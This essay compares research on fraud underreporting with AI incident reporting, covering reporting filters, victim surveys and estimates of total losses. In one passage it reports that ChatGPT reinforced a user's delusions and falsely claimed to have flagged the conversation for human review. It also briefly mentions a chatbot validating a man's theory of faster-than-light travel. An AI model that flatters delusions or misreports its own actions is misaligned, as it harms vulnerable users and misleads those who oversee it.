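# What fraud underreporting teaches about AI incident reporting

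## How frauds and AI incidents come to be counted

Fraud underreporting is the gap between the frauds that occur and those reported to an authority. Criminologists and consumer agencies have studied it for decades because official fraud figures rely mostly on victims' complaints, and most victims do not complain. AI incident reporting is newer. It includes public databases of harm from AI and new laws that require some AI companies to notify a regulator when something goes wrong. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, though each law and database has its own definition, which may be narrower or broader.

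Records of frauds and of AI incidents both miss cases, and some events are both a fraud and an AI incident. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman who sent 830,000 euros to someone who used AI-generated images and video to pose as Brad Pitt. Fraud researchers have had time to look for the missing cases, using surveys and lists of known victims, while people who study AI incidents still work mainly from news stories.

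### Two victims

In 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, took a call from a man who claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played an AI clone of the daughter's voice that sounded as if she were having a panic attack. The daughter was fine, but Del Mastro stayed on the line for five hours and sent $5,000, which she could not get back (WSHU, *Seniors lost $8 billion to AI scams last year*, 2026). Her story is public because she appeared as a witness at a US Senate hearing on 29 July (Senate Aging Committee, *The AI Deception Machine*, 2026).

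Testimony does not add to any crime statistic, however. If Del Mastro also filed a complaint with the FBI and mentioned the cloned voice, her loss belongs in the bureau's AI-related total for 2026. If she filed without mentioning the voice, her loss belongs in the fraud figures but probably not in the AI total. If she only called her bank, her loss might not appear in either.

Over 21 days and some 300 hours in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a small-business owner from Ontario, in the belief that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He stopped believing this with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and then wrote repeatedly to support staff at OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. The staff sent largely generic replies, some of them about personalisation settings, and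 did not escalate the case to the company's safety team. This account comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole conversation, as reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Adler also found that ChatGPT had repeatedly generated messages saying it had flagged the conversation for human review as a high-severity incident, which it had no ability to do.

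Brooks had recognised the harm, kept the evidence and told the company, but his case was still not in any public dataset. It entered one because the New York Times published his story on 8 August 2025, about three months after the events. The OECD's automated news monitor has an entry with the same date, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), which gathers seven articles from four days. Brooks later sued OpenAI in Los Angeles, and his *Amended Complaint* (2025) is a second public record of the same harm.

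### Who keeps the records

Five kinds of collector matter for what follows.

- Consumer Sentinel is a database that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, runs for law enforcement. It pools the FTC's own complaints with those from nearly 180 data sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.
- The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is where the public reports online crime to the FBI. It now averages a few thousand complaints a day.
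- The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, which human editors then sort into incidents.
- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds news coverage automatically and uses language models to classify it.
- Regulators in a few places receive mandatory reports, meaning notices that the law obliges a company or institution to send about defined events. The European Union and California have such laws for AI, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

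This list doesn't include every place where American scam victims can complain. Eight federal agencies take scam complaints from consumers, according to *Consumer Protection* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress. The FBI also contributes to Sentinel, so a single complaint to IC3 can be counted in both IC3's and Sentinel's totals, and the two should not be added together.

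### Six filters

The path of Brooks's case from harm to database follows a general pattern. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that an AI harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. Most of these filters have a counterpart in fraud.

| Filter | For an AI incident | For a fraud |
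|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone is able to notice it | The victim realises that the investment, official or suitor was fake |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that an AI system played a part | Matters only for counts of AI-enabled fraud |
| Recording | Someone makes a record of the harm, and it survives | Payments usually leave a bank record unprompted |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | The victim, a relative or a bank contacts an authority |
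| Capture | The database picks up the report | Near-automatic if the victim files with the agency that keeps the database |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The complaint fits the agency's categories |

Fraud and AI harms are both hard to detect, but a fraud tends to end with the victim discovering it. Lynn Knox told a California legislative hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, that after she handed a courier the last of her savings, she found that the scammers' phone numbers no longer worked, except for one that belonged to a garage-door company in Texas. Someone there told her she had probably been scammed, and she then called her bank's fraud department. Many AI harms are never discovered this way. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees one refusal, and the operator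 may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

A developer can sometimes detect what its users do not report. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites a figure of 800 million weekly users, which would make that about 560,000 people a week. Complaint files and news archives could not have produced this estimate. It is not a count of AI incidents, however, because many of those people were presumably ill already and the estimate does not address whether the chatbot made anything worse.

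Counting frauds and counting AI incidents differ most clearly in attribution. A fraud can be counted even if the victim doesn't know how the scammer made the voice, but a count of AI-enabled fraud depends on what victims noticed. The FBI first made such a count in its report on 2025, with 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau warned that these figures could be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported. It had confirmed AI's involvement in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, about 7%. People can also attribute too much fraud to AI. The WSHU headline about Del Mastro's hearing put seniors' losses to "AI scams" at $8 billion, roughly nine times the FBI's AI-related total for victims of all ages, so it must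 have included much fraud that nobody had linked to AI.

Fraud agencies and AI incident databases also collect cases differently. An agency that takes complaints directly has a report as soon as the victim submits it. AIID and AIM rely mostly on a journalist having covered the case, which heavily favours some harms over others. Mengesha and colleagues expect high odds of inclusion for acute, novel and plainly AI-related harm to an articulate English-speaking victim, such as a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral. Slow or diffuse harm to people on the margins has low odds in their view, particularly in unregulated sectors.

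These biases multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one type of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. About 26% of the first type would reach the database, but under 2% of the second. A modest difference at each filter would make the first type almost seventeen times as likely to be recorded.

### What a rising count can mean

Even a database with stable filters would leave the reader of its totals with a problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes the willingness and ability to report with the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use. As an identity:

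reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach a given recipient. The recipient has to be named because the same frauds can have a high reporting rate to banks and a very low one to the FTC.

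Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a year and causes harm in one of every thousand. If 5% of those harms are reported to the regulator, the regulator receives 50 reports. The next year, the regulator receives 100.

| | Conversations | Harms per 1,000 | Reporting rate | Harmful events | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
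| The chatbot becomes more harmful | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Reporting improves | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

The regulator sees only the last column. In one of these worlds it should investigate what the developer changed, while in another nothing has got worse and the rise may only reflect a better complaint form. In real years all three factors change together, and they can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot replies to American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while such conversations tripled. On those rough figures, the harm rate fell by almost half even though total harm rose.

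Fraud statistics have the same ambiguity. Sentinel received roughly 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). The Sentinel team also added 70 data sources that year, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Some of the increase may therefore be fraud that earlier counts would have missed, and we can't tell how much from the two totals alone. A stable count can also hide change. The number of fraud reports was stable in 2024, but the FTC found that the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

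Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate gives an estimate of how many harmful events occurred. At a 5% reporting rate, each report stands for 20 events, but the rate itself is hard to determine. The calculation also assumes that each report describes one real event, which is often untrue of AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* groups several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced into one entry. AIM can split one event into several entries when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

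Exposure is hardest to measure when someone causes the harm on purpose. A carmaker can count miles driven, but nobody can tell how many calls voice-cloning scammers made last year, because the scammers don't disclose them and people who hang up rarely report them.

### Complaints and surveys

The usual way to find a reporting rate is to compare complaint data with a victim survey. Complaint data come from victims or witnesses who chose to contact an organisation. A victim survey asks a random sample of the population about harm they have suffered, whether or not they reported it. Deevy and Beals (2013), in *The Scope of the Problem*, an overview from Stanford's Financial Fraud Research Center, explain what each can do. Agencies compile complaints regularly, in large numbers and from all over the country, so the data are useful for spotting changes and comparing places, but they contain nothing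 about people who did not report.

Surveys reach some of those people, but fraud in any one year is fairly rare, so a survey needs a large and expensive sample to find enough victims. Respondents forget small losses. They also misdate vivid events, reporting a fraud from three years ago as if it had happened last year, which inflates the estimate. Some will not admit to an interviewer that a stranger fooled them. Victims who still believe in the investment cannot report the fraud to a pollster or the police, so the detection filter affects surveys too. A survey estimate is normally much larger than the matching complaint total, but it is still not the true total.

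Deevy and Beals seem right not to fault the agencies for the smaller number, since the agencies' data serve a different purpose.

### What a report is for

A fraud victim who wants the money back has to quickly tell the bank or payment company that moved it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Bill Whitaker, who was 75, told his wife about a software-refund scam three days after it began, and their bank recovered $8,000 of about $28,000. According to GAO, the FTC advises most people who report a loss to contact the payment company. A victim who does only that may never appear in a public count.

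Investigators want names, payment details and many complaints about the same culprit. Sentinel suits them well but does much less to warn the public. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* needed a public records request to establish that an FTC database held about 200 complaints against AI companies including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, on ChatGPT users' mental-health complaints, also relied on a public records request.

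One well-described case can be enough for a warning. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1151* is based on a single newspaper article about a man who went to hospital after ChatGPT validated his theory of faster-than-light travel. A chatbot designer can learn from that entry, but it provides almost no information about how often such incidents happen, beyond the fact that at least one has.

Measuring frequency requires fixed definitions and a steady set of reporters, which conflicts with the other aims. When the FTC adds a source to Sentinel, detectives have more to search, but that year's total becomes harder to compare with the previous year's. GAO found that there was no government-wide estimate of scams, even though federal agencies hold many complaints. The FBI disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it help produce one.

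Reports from companies raise a further conflict, between safety learning, which aims to prevent accidents, and accountability, which assigns responsibility for them. Wei and Heim (2025) draw this distinction in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Safety learning benefits from reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and a company has little reason to volunteer those to an agency that might fine it. Wei and Heim found that few systems in practice try to serve both goals. They suggest that pursuing both for AI may take separate systems, for instance a voluntary channel like the ones the Federal Aviation Administration runs for pilots and air traffic controllers, and another through which citizens' reports can lead to an audit.

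## Surveys of fraud victims: how many report, and to whom

Most of what we know about fraud reporting rates comes from asking victims whom they told. The FTC asked American adults this in its 2005, 2011 and 2017 fraud surveys, and *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combines the answers. In about 45% of cases, the victim had complained to someone other than family or friends, and this share was stable across the three surveys.

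Few of those complaints went to an investigator. About 30% of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, who was often the fraudster, and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Under 3% complained to any government body. Roughly half of those went to the local police or a local consumer agency, and less than 1% of victims told a federal agency. Just over 2% told a Better Business Bureau, one of a network of private organisations that take complaints about companies. In total, 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a bureau.

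The reporting rate for the same group of victims is 45%, 12% or under 3%, depending on who receives the report. An official who used the 45% figure to estimate the share of victims in the government's own files would overestimate it by a factor of at least fifteen.

The reporting rate also depends on the type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had not agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, compared with under 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. Someone who finds a wrong charge on a statement can call the company, whereas someone who pays for a fake repair may well go on believing that the computer had a virus. Around 20% of debt-relief victims told the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If the two frauds had equal numbers of victims, complaint files would hold at least twenty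 debt-relief cases for every weight-loss case. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when some kinds of event are more likely than others to enter the data.

### Two more American surveys

The Justice Department's statistics bureau added questions about fraud to its national crime survey in the last three months of 2017. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) found that 14% of victims had told the police, 31% a payment provider and 10% a federal consumer agency, a category that included the FTC, the tax authority and the FBI's IC3. Reporting again varied by type of fraud. Among victims of someone who posed as a lover, friend or relative, 37% went to the police, compared with 10% of people cheated over a product or service.

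Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) has much higher figures. In January and February 2026, Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults from its randomly recruited panel, by web and post. It asked whether, during 2025, a scammer had tricked them or anyone in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account. It then asked the 472 people who described such a scam whom the victim had told. In 79% of cases, the victim had told at least one organisation, most often a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%).

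| Survey | Bank or payment provider | Police | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2005 to 2017 | 12% | 1.5%, including local consumer agencies | Under 1% |
| Justice Department, 2017 | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 55% bank, 25% payment app | 18% state or local | 13% FTC or federal law enforcement |

Victims may have become more willing to report since 2017, but some of the gap probably comes from how the surveys were designed. Gallup asked only about the household's most costly scam of the year, and people report large losses more often. Federal authorities received reports of 3% of the scams that cost under $125 and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

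Gallup also counted victims who later recovered their money. The FTC's researchers generally excluded people who ended up paying nothing and, in most billing cases, those who got a refund from the seller. Some of these people must have got their money back by complaining, so excluding them lowers the measured rate of complaining.

### Whether victims did report

Fraud victims' survey answers about where they reported don't always match agencies' own counts. The Justice Department hired RTI International, a research institute, to check its fraud survey against other data. In the resulting review, *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey*, Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023) calculated that about 170,000 victims said they had told a Better Business Bureau in 2017, while the bureaus' scam database held about 31,000 reports. Victims claimed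 to have made about 58,000 complaints to IC3, which recorded about 230,000.

Neither gap proves that anyone misreported. The bureaus do not necessarily put every complaint into that database, and victims may confuse one agency with another. IC3's total can include several complaints from one person, as well as attempts in which the target lost no money, which the survey excluded. Sampling error is also large. The survey's 66,229 respondents included only about 800 fraud victims, of whom 1.9% named IC3, so the estimate of 58,000 rests on about sixteen people. Reporting rates for a single agency are the least reliable numbers in these surveys, although they are the numbers that agency most needs.

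### England and Wales

The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people at home every year, so its estimates can be compared with reports for the same period. In October 2026 the Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, estimated 4.5 million frauds against individuals in the year to June 2026, up 11% on the year before. Over the same year, victims reported 348,944 fraud offences directly to Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud in December 2025.

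Dividing one by the other gives about 8%, or one fraud in thirteen. This is only a rough reporting rate, because recorded crime also covers victims outside the survey, such as tourists and children. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an official estimate of one in seven for the year to September 2024. That estimate includes reports to the police as well as to Action Fraud, so the two figures do not show that reporting has fallen.

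Companies supply far more records than victims do. In the year to June 2026, UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, passed about a million reports to Report Fraud, and Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, passed on another 405,990. The number from UK Finance rose by 79% in a year. The Office for National Statistics attributes this mainly to closer engagement with UK Finance's members, and its survey estimate of bank and credit account fraud rose by only 13%. Someone who saw only the industry reports could easily have mistaken a change in reporting for a large rise in fraud.

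### From one adult in eighty to one in two

The surveys differ even more on the number of victims, which is the denominator of the reporting rate. The highest estimate comes from a pilot that Stanford researchers ran with the FINRA Foundation, the investor-education arm of the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Half of the pilot's respondents had been victims within a year, according to *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud* (DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy, 2017). The FTC's estimate for 2017 was 15.9% of adults, or 40 million people (Anderson, 2019, *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States*). The UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* gives a figure of about one adult in 14 for England and Wales.

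| Survey | Respondents | Victims within about a year |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Foundation pilot, 2016 | 2,000 members of an online panel, not a random sample | 50.3% |
| FTC, 2017 | 3,717 adults, by phone | 15.9% |
| England and Wales, year to September 2025 | Random sample of households, face to face | About 7% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 5,173 adults, by web or post | 6% |
| Justice Department, 2017 | 66,229 adults, in person or by phone | 1.25% |

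The Justice Department's result surprised its statisticians, who had expected about 12%, according to Langton and colleagues. Fraud may have grown between 2017 and 2025, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the FTC and Justice Department surveys. They took place in the same year and country, and one estimate is almost thirteen times the other.

### What counts as fraud

Some of the difference comes from how the surveys defined fraud. The FTC's survey covered 21 types, including bills for things the consumer had never ordered. It left out investment fraud, romance scams and scams in which someone impersonates a grandchild in trouble, all of which the Justice Department included. Weight-loss products were the most common specific fraud in the FTC's results. The FTC counted a buyer as a victim if the seller had promised easy weight loss, or weight loss without diet or exercise, and the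 buyer had lost less than half the weight expected. By that definition, 2.6% of adults were victims of weight-loss fraud alone, twice the Justice Department's figure for all fraud combined.

The English and Welsh survey counts the misuse of bank cards and accounts, which Gallup left out unless someone had personally tricked the victim. It also counts frauds in which the victim ultimately lost no money. The Office for National Statistics estimated that about 3 million of the 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. In the remaining 900,000 or so, roughly a fifth of all incidents, victims did not get all their money back. The victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of incidents.

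If a survey counts attempted fraud, the attempts can far outnumber the cases in which someone responded or lost money. Langton and colleagues cite a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, in which 2% of respondents had lost money to fraud, 6.8% had at least responded to a fraudulent offer and 67% had received one.

Changing the definition of a victim can double the Justice Department's estimate but cannot bring it near the FTC's 15.9%. Morgan gives results under five definitions. If everyone who said yes to an opening question counts, 1.6% of adults were victims. The figure falls to 0.78% if people cheated over jobs, products or services count only when they tried to get their money back and had no chance of succeeding. Most of the people whom the FTC would have counted must therefore have said no to the opening questions or never heard one that fitted their case.

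### Prompts and false alarms

The FTC's interviewers described specific experiences, such as paying someone who had promised to remove "negative, but true, information" from a credit record, and never asked people whether they had been victims of fraud. The Justice Department's interviewers started with broad categories, such as paying for products or services that people "NEVER received or that turned out to be a SCAM", and asked about credit repair only if people said yes. Langton and colleagues suggest that such a general question may not remind people of a particular incident.

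People may also have been discouraged from disclosing fraud because the questions came as a supplement to a survey about crime. DeLiema and colleagues cite earlier Stanford research in which presenting a fraud survey as a crime survey made women and people over 65 less likely to disclose fraud. Their own pilot therefore avoided the words "fraud", "scam" and "victim" and asked about negative financial experiences.

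The survey questions picked up many incidents that were not fraud. Almost 43% of respondents reported consumer fraud, but when the researchers read the descriptions some had typed, they found poor customer service, billing errors and shoddy goods. Some people had also entered one incident under several headings. About 20% of the sample believed that someone had deliberately defrauded them. The Justice Department had the same problem when it tested its questions on about 340 people. Early versions picked up honest investments that had lost money and fast food that did not look like its picture. The department tightened the wording until such answers became rare, which may also have excluded some real victims.

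The FTC's rules, by contrast, probably counted too many people as victims. They included anyone who bought into a business opportunity and earned less than half of what the seller had led them to expect. Langton and colleagues point out that this could include a person who simply did not work very hard. The true figure for 2017 is most likely between 1.25% and 15.9%, and I see no way to narrow that range much from the surveys alone.

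Counting people who were merely disappointed as fraud victims distorts reporting rates as well as prevalence, because they have little reason to call the police. In the FTC surveys, 4.8% of victims told the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with 20.9% in the Justice Department's survey. Multiplying each rate by its survey's prevalence estimate gives the share of all adults who complained to such a body, which is about 0.8% for the FTC and 0.3% for the Justice Department. The FTC's estimate of the share of adults who were victims is thirteen times the Justice Department's, but its estimate of the share who complained is only about three times as high. The FTC's broader definition seems to have added mainly people who never complained to an official body, and many of them may not have experienced anything that such a body would call fraud. A low reporting rate can therefore reflect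 a broad definition of fraud as much as victims' failure to report.

### Memory and missing respondents

Surveys find more victims when they ask about a longer stretch of time, called the recall period. In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults said a scammer had taken money from them at some point in their adult lives, four times the share who said it had happened in 2025. But all five surveys in the table asked about roughly one year, so the recall period cannot explain why their results differ. Misdated incidents could explain a little of the difference. The pilot's researchers removed people who first reported a fraud and then dated it to more than a year before the survey.

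Non-response is harder to assess, since nobody knows what the missing people would have said. A third of people who started the FINRA Foundation pilot did not finish it, and the researchers had no demographic information about them. In England and Wales, only 48% of those selected took part in the year to March 2026. The Office for National Statistics acknowledges that this is far below past levels but concluded from a review that it had done little harm to the estimates.

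Suppose 7% of respondents were victims and 52% of the sample did not respond. If nonrespondents were victims half as often as respondents, the true figure would be about 5%, and if they were victims twice as often, nearly 11%. Nonresponse errors of this size would be serious for anyone tracking a trend, but they are small compared with the differences caused by the questions asked. Surveys also miss some people by design. The English and Welsh survey leaves out care homes, and online and telephone surveys are unlikely to reach people with serious cognitive impairment, who may be among the easiest to defraud.

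### Asking about harm from AI

A survey that asked people whether AI had harmed them in the past year would repeat most of these mistakes. Some respondents would think of a chatbot's clumsy answer, others of a job they feared losing, and a person who had followed a chatbot's bad medical advice might not think of it as harm from AI. An interviewer could instead describe specific events, as the FTC's method suggests, and ask whether the respondent had acted on a chatbot's advice about health, money or the law that turned out to be wrong, what happened next and what they lost. DeLiema and colleagues recommend asking about ordinary disappointments first, so that respondents don't report them when asked about real harm. Follow-up questions would let researchers publish results under several definitions, as the Justice Department did.

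A survey should ask separately about the AI system's part in the event. Gallup asked whether the scam had involved AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes, but Gallup warned that victims may find this hard to judge. If victims also described the call or message, a researcher could judge this separately.

The survey should ask separately about each possible recipient of a report, including the developer, the business that used the system, a doctor, a bank, the police, a regulator and a journalist. A single question about whether the victim reported the harm would be nearly useless. Allan Brooks, who wrote repeatedly to OpenAI about his delusions, could truthfully have answered yes, although no regulator would have learned anything from his messages. The survey should also ask which agency the person contacted and roughly when, so that researchers can check some of the answers against the agency's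 records.

Even a good questionnaire would measure rare harms poorly. If an AI harm struck one adult in a thousand, a survey of Gallup's size would find about five victims. If just 1% of the other respondents said yes by mistake, they would add about fifty more, and the estimates of prevalence and the reporting rate would mostly reflect people who had not been harmed. Researchers would need a much larger sample, and they would have to collect and read a written description of each event. The survey would still miss people who never learn of the harm, such as applicants turned down by a biased credit-scoring model. In that case, the evidence has to come from the lender's own records.

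## Turning complaints into totals: why the estimates disagree

American estimates of total fraud losses, calculated by dividing reported losses by a reporting rate, differ widely. The FTC alone published two for 2024, one six times the other.

*Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), an annual FTC report to Congress, says consumers reported losing $12.8 billion in 2024 and estimates the true loss at between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by about seven. Gallup asked people what they had lost, rather than starting from complaints, and projected their answers to the whole adult population.

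| Estimate | Year | Reported losses | Estimated losses | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, low | 2024 | $12.8 billion to Sentinel | $31.3 billion | 2.4 |
| FTC, high | 2024 | $12.8 billion to Sentinel | $195.9 billion | 15.3 |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2024 | $16.6 billion to the FBI | $119 billion | 7.1 |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $20.9 billion to the FBI | $148.2 billion | 7.1 |
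| Gallup | 2025 | $15.9 billion to Sentinel | $68 billion | 4.3 |

The last column shows the multiplier, the estimated total divided by the reported one. The estimates also differ in scope. The FBI's figures include losses by businesses and crimes such as ransomware, while Gallup counted only scams in which someone tricked an adult out of money. But scope can't explain the gap between the FTC's two figures, because both start from the same reports.

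### The FTC's low and high estimates

The FTC sorted reported losses by size and divided each group by an assumed reporting rate. It had some evidence about reporting rates for smaller losses. Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, had checked whether customers in nine of the agency's fraud cases had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average.

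| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion (100% reported) | about $176 billion (6.7% reported) |
| Total | about $12.7 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

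The entire difference comes from the row for losses of $10,000 or more. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the FTC had no measured reporting rate for losses that large.

Neither extreme is likely to be right. In Gallup's survey, federal authorities heard about only 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more, so probably not every victim who loses $10,000 files a complaint. The FTC calls the low estimate very conservative. But in Raval's cases, reporting rose with the size of the loss, and it probably doesn't stop rising at exactly $1,000. If half of the losses of $10,000 or more were reported to Sentinel, the same arithmetic would give a total of about $43 billion. The total would be $79 billion at 20% and $138 billion at 10%.

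The FTC warned that its range reflected considerable uncertainty, but people tend to cite only the high figure. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) gave $196 billion a year as the FTC's estimate and left out the low figure of $31.3 billion.

The FTC's estimates imply that people aged 60 and over lost about 2 to 15 times what they reported in 2024, much the same multiplier as for all adults. The multiplier is easily misread as 4 to 34, because the FTC put older people's reported losses at $2.4 billion and estimated their true losses at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The $2.4 billion excludes complaints that came through the FBI and everyone who did not give an age. For its estimates, the FTC added the FBI complaints back and assumed that people who withheld their age were as old, on average, as people who had lost similar amounts and gave it. These two steps raise older people's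 reported losses to about $5.3 billion before any allowance for victims who did not report.

### Why money needs its own reporting rate

Suppose fraudsters cheat 100 people. Ninety lose $500 each and ten lose $50,000 each. Three percent of the first group and 20% of the second report the fraud to federal authorities, which are the reporting rates in Gallup's survey for the scams with the smallest and largest losses.

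| | Victims | Total loss | Reporting rate | Expected reports | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $500 | 90 | $45,000 | 3% | 2.7 | $1,350 |
| Lost $50,000 | 10 | $500,000 | 20% | 2.0 | $100,000 |
| All | 100 | $545,000 | 4.7% | 4.7 | $101,350 |

An analyst who knows only the overall reporting rate will divide $101,350 by 4.7% and conclude that the victims lost about $2.16 million. They lost $545,000, so the estimate is almost four times the true loss. The same rate gives the right number of victims, because 4.7 reports divided by 0.047 is 100, but it fails for money because the few victims who reported had lost far more than most. Dividing by 4.7% multiplies the reported losses by 21.3, but the right multiplier is 5.4, because the reports covered 18.6% of the dollars.

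The size of the error has a general formula. If *p* is a victim's chance of reporting and *L* is the victim's loss, then

estimated total ÷ true total = 1 + cov(*p*, *L*) ÷ (mean *p* × mean *L*)

The covariance, cov(*p*, *L*), is positive when people who lose more are more likely to report, and the estimate is then too high. It is zero when reporting is unrelated to the size of the loss, which is the only case where the same reporting rate applies to both victims and dollars. If shame kept the people who lost the most from reporting, the covariance would be negative and the estimate too low. In the example, the formula gives 3.96.

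The remedy is to use a separate reporting rate for each size of loss. Dividing $1,350 by 3% and $100,000 by 20%, then adding the results, recovers the true $545,000. The FTC attempted this but lacked a rate for large losses.

### The sevenfold multiplier

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, divided $16.6 billion in reported losses by a single reporting rate, 14%, to estimate total losses of about $119 billion. The rate was the share of fraud victims in the Justice Department's 2017 survey who had told the police. The group acknowledged that this rate counted incidents rather than dollars, and that people with larger losses may report more often. It kept the 14% because it knew of no reliable national rate for dollars, and it showed that the total would be $83 billion at a 20% rate and $166 billion at 10%.

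It nevertheless described $119 billion as a floor, which doesn't follow. If people report large losses more often, more than 14% of the money lost is reported to the authorities, and the total is below $119 billion. The group also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. That rate would put total losses at about $64 billion. The group suggests that Pew's rate may be too high for fraud victims in general, since Pew asked only people who had lost money. But the estimate is of money lost, so those are the right people to ask.

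Another problem is that the 14% rate is the share of victims who told any police force, while the losses are those reported to the FBI's IC3. In the same Justice Department survey, only 1.9% of victims named IC3, and dividing the FBI's 2025 total by 1.9% would give an implausible $1.1 trillion. So the 14% is probably too high for the share of victims who complain to IC3 and too low for the share of large losses that get reported. These errors push the total in opposite directions, and it's impossible to say how nearly they cancel.

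Using a single reporting rate also causes problems when the total is broken down by type of crime, because reporting rates differ. In its July 2026 update, the Consumer Federation of America multiplied the $929 million that people reported losing to romance and confidence scams by 7.1 to get $6.6 billion. But in the Justice Department survey that supplied the 14%, 37% of people cheated by a supposed lover, friend or relative had gone to the police. At that rate the figure would be about $2.5 billion. The federation also multiplied about $3 billion of business email compromise, in which criminals redirect a payment by taking over or imitating an email account, by the same number to get $21.6 billion. Much of that money belongs to companies, and the survey covered only individuals.

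A fixed multiplier also can't show whether fraud is rising or victims are just reporting more of it. The group's estimate rose by 25.8% between 2024 and 2025 because the losses reported to the FBI rose by 25.8%. If some of that increase came from victims being more willing to complain, each extra dollar they reported added seven dollars of supposedly new fraud to the estimate.

The Consumer Federation of America found that its total agreed with much of the other research it checked, but some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. One comparison was with the FTC's estimate that consumers lost $137.4 billion in 2022, when they reported losing $9 billion. The group inferred that about 7% of losses reach official statistics. If the FTC used the same method as it did for 2024, it had assumed a reporting rate of 6.7% for nearly all the money, so the 7% just restates the FTC's assumption.

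A survey by IPX1031, a company that handles property exchanges, found that 30% of adults had been victims in the past year, with an average loss of $1,600, which implies a total of about $128 billion. Gallup found about a fifth as many victims, with losses almost three times as large. The two surveys disagree so much about how many people lose money and how much they lose that neither offers much support for a total that happens to fall near its own.

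### Gallup's estimate and extreme losses

Gallup estimated losses from a survey, so it didn't need a reporting rate. It multiplied the share of adults who said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025 (5.8%) by the number of American adults (267 million) and the victims' average loss ($4,371), for a total of about $68 billion. This total includes money that victims later recovered and omits second scams in the same household.

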